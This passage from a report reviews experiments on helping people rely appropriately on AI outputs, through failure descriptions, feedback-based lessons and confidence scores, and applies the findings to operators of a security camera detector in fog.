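A more specific warning tells people which kinds of case the system gets wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another had an AI's answers, and a third had the same answers with notes about the AI's weak points. A note appeared only beside cases of a type the AI often got wrong, such as pictures of two similar woodpeckers.

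The researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 that carried a note. People with the AI and the notes did better than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on reviews (95% interval 6 to 22) and 8 points on birds (0 to 16), but no better on satellite images.

A deployer that already has a system needs to compare the AI with notes to the AI without them. Adding the notes didn't significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

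The results for particular types of case help to explain when notes work:

- **Woodpeckers.** People who had only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. The notes removed this disadvantage. Most people can tell the two woodpeckers apart once they know they need to look.
- **Short reviews and reviews full of exclamation marks.** The notes made no significant difference. People working alone got only 56% of all reviews right, so knowing that the AI was probably wrong left them with little better than a guess.
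- **Satellite images.** People working alone were already about 90% accurate, and those with the AI caught its mistakes without any notes.

In the review task, each review was either genuine or fake, so someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a note appeared would have got 7 of 10 right. The notes gave the AI's accuracy, but readers had to work out for themselves that reversing its answer would help. Telling them "the opposite answer is usually right" might have been more useful than telling them "the model is 20% accurate".

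Cabrera and colleagues also concluded, on weak evidence, that the notes led people to rely more on the AI in ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. With notes, accuracy was about 7 points higher on ordinary reviews and about 1 point higher on ordinary satellite images, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Practice with feedback

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people when to use an AI. Their software compared people's answers with the AI's to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on it too much or too little. A language model then described each group in words, such as a highway with little traffic at night.

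Each group became a short lesson. The learner answered an example and saw whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the group's description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI were on such cases. They could also look through more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested these lessons on two tasks, with about 50 online workers in each condition. In one task, workers decided whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Some workers got the lessons, some got on-screen advice to use or ignore the AI, and some got both.

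| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI and advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and advice on screen, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons improved accuracy by 5.4 points, or about one more correct photograph in 20. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 9 points. On-screen advice without lessons improved accuracy by 4.2 points, which chance could explain. The two gains differ by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance too, so these results don't show that lessons help more than on-screen advice.

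On exam questions, the lessons had no effect. The AI was so much better than the people that following it was usually right, and Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often included signs of uncertainty, which people may already have used to decide when to be careful. With on-screen advice alone, accuracy fell by about 5 points, though this could be chance, and people took six seconds longer on each question.

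All participants in these experiments saw a card very similar to a model card before some of them received lessons. The experiments therefore measured the effect of adding lessons to a card, but not the effect of the card itself.

However, some of the accuracy figures on the traffic-light card were hard to apply when using the AI. The AI was 90% accurate on photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62% with one to four, and 86% with none. A developer can use these figures, but someone trying to find out whether a photograph contains a traffic light can't, because they would already need to know the answer. The figures for daytime and for roads without cars were more practical, because people can usually judge those conditions for themselves. A gun detector's card has the same problem if it lists results for "partly hidden weapons" but not for crowded corridors.

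In an earlier study, the same group asked people to work out the AI's weak points from examples. Only half described them accurately, and those who did made better decisions. Those people may just have been more careful, but the result is a good reason to state in a lesson when the AI fails instead of hoping that staff will infer it.

### Confidence scores and language models

A confidence score changes with each output, so it could help people decide when to rely on the AI without remembering a rule. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice. People shown the AI's confidence followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. People shown a chart of its past performance still tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. Asking people questions that made them examine the AI's suggestion also helped.

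A related method is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Research cited in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) found that this reduces over-reliance. A control room could ask operators to judge an image before showing them the detector's score. But this would lengthen each check, and in the earlier example with two operators and 120 alerts an hour, adding nine seconds per check quadrupled the average wait.

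With language models, the results depend heavily on the task and the form of the warning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies tried highlighting doubtful passages and adding expressions of uncertainty, but only some of these methods helped people rely on the models appropriately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that adding an explanation to an AI's answer on visual puzzles made people more confident but no more accurate. On law school admission test questions, a language model's explanations worked better than the other formats tested, both in getting people to accept correct answers and in helping them reject wrong ones.

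*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on mistaken AI advice, distinguishes between being sceptical of an AI's answer, checking it and relying on it. A general warning could make people more sceptical without improving their decisions, because they may reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found signs of the same trade-off even though participants got no warning. In a task about art, non-experts answered 51% of certain questions correctly by themselves but 34% after an AI gave them misleading advice. The people who resisted bad advice best tended to do worse on the questions where the AI was right (a correlation of about −0.42), so some of them may have been ignoring the AI altogether.

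The same research tested professionals on a dermatology task. Misleading advice reduced their accuracy from 51% to 44%, a smaller drop than in the art task. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own answer about 85% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts in the art task. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts need only be told to trust AI less.

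### Recognising the case and having an alternative

A worked example shows how the benefit of telling operators where a system fails can disappear. A detector raises 1,000 alerts, 200 of them in fog. It is right about 50% of the alerts in fog and 95% of the others. The operator can use a second camera instead, which gives the right answer 80% of the time in any weather.

| What the operator does | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
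|---|---|
| Always follows the detector | 860 |
| Uses the second camera in fog | 920 |
| Notices the fog only half the time | 890 |
| Uses the second camera in fog, but it is right only 50% of the time there | 860 |
| Uses the second camera in fog and for half of the other alerts | 860 |

The warning about fog is accurate in every row. With it, an operator who recognises fog and has a good second camera makes 60 more correct decisions, but an operator whose second camera is as bad as the detector makes no more than before. There is also no net gain if the warning makes the operator doubt half of the clear-weather alerts, because the added mistakes cancel out the improvement in fog.

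A tester therefore has to count decisions on right and wrong outputs separately. If a trial counted only how many of the detector's mistakes people caught, the operator in the last row would get a perfect score.

The worked example is about alerts, but an operator also has to decide what to make of a quiet screen. The four kinds of information differ more there:

| Information | Help with a doubtful alert | Help with a quiet screen in fog |
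|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | The same for every alert | Little, unless it includes the hit rate |
| Description of failures | Good, if the operator recognises the condition | Good, if it covers misses and gives an alternative |
| Confidence score on each alert | Good, if the scores are calibrated at the site | None, because there is no alert to score |
| Practice with feedback | Good, if the examples resemble the site | Good, if the examples include missed intruders |

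Confidence scores have produced some of the most encouraging results in experiments, but an operator gets no score for an intruder the camera never detected. Where missed detections are the main concern, operators need descriptions of where the system fails, as well as practice.

### From experiments to long shifts

Most of these results come from online workers who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance, of which 20 used lay people or crowd workers and about seven used simulated AI instead of a real system. Simulating the AI's answers lets researchers control its mistakes but also makes them unusually frequent. Cabrera and colleagues used this method, and their AI was wrong on 8 of 30 cases.

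If an AI failed once in 1,000 cases, 25 people who each saw 30 cases would together see fewer than one failure on average. People who expect a mistake every few minutes probably read warnings more carefully than a guard who hasn't seen a mistake for a month.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how much people forget over weeks or under time pressure. Cabrera and colleagues put each note beside the case it applied to, and Mozannar and colleagues tested people straight after the lessons, so nobody had to remember a rule for weeks or find it while busy with something else. Cabrera and colleagues also couldn't draw conclusions from their participants' working times, because online workers often take breaks.

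Experience could also lead operators to distrust the document, because they may rarely see the failures it warns about. Suppose an intruder crosses a fence on one foggy night in 200, and the camera misses 32% of people in fog, as in the earlier conditions table. The camera then misses an intruder on only about one foggy night in 625. An operator who works 100 foggy nights has an 85% chance of never being on duty when that happens, and may not find out if it does.

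Yin and colleagues found that a summary of 20 cases cancelled most of the effect of a stated accuracy figure. Their participants saw a correct score, but an operator's experience in fog is misleading because nobody reports the misses. Seeded tests can correct this if the supervisor tells operators the results, including how many test intruders the camera missed in fog.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* also reports an experiment in which the quality of an AI's advice dropped partway through. People's performance fell sharply, then partly recovered as they adjusted. If control room managers know that an update has made a detector worse, they should tell operators rather than let them find out as their performance drops.

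A deployer could find out whether a warning works on real shifts by showing it on randomly chosen shifts and comparing the results of seeded tests with and without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% correct decisions, it would need about 150 tests with the warning and 150 without, which would take 15 weeks at 20 tests a week. The trial would probably understate the benefit, because operators may remember the warning on shifts when it isn't shown.

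### What belongs in the card, in training and on the screen

The card should include the full results for each condition, because managers and trainers need them to decide what operators should learn and see. None of these experiments showed that a card by itself improves decisions about individual cases. It would be unwise to rely on operators to remember a figure for performance in fog months after reading it in a card.

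Training is the best place to practise recognising the conditions in which a system fails, particularly those in which it raises no alert. The lessons by Mozannar and colleagues are a good model because participants answered first, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read a rule that covered similar cases. A control room could use its own recordings for similar lessons. About half the lessons should show the system working well, so that staff don't learn to distrust it in general.

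The screen should show the few warnings that operators need at a particular moment. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be simple, actionable, and limited to common or serious failures, since people begin to ignore messages that appear all the time. A permanent banner stating that AI can make mistakes doesn't identify a particular failure or give operators anything to do about it. A better message, shown only when the far marker post disappears from view, would be: "Fog: the camera misses about 1 person in 3. Turn on the fence sensor."

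That message works only if there is a fence sensor. If operators have no second camera, sensor or guard to turn to, better wording won't improve their decisions. The deployer has to provide an alternative or stop relying on the camera in fog.
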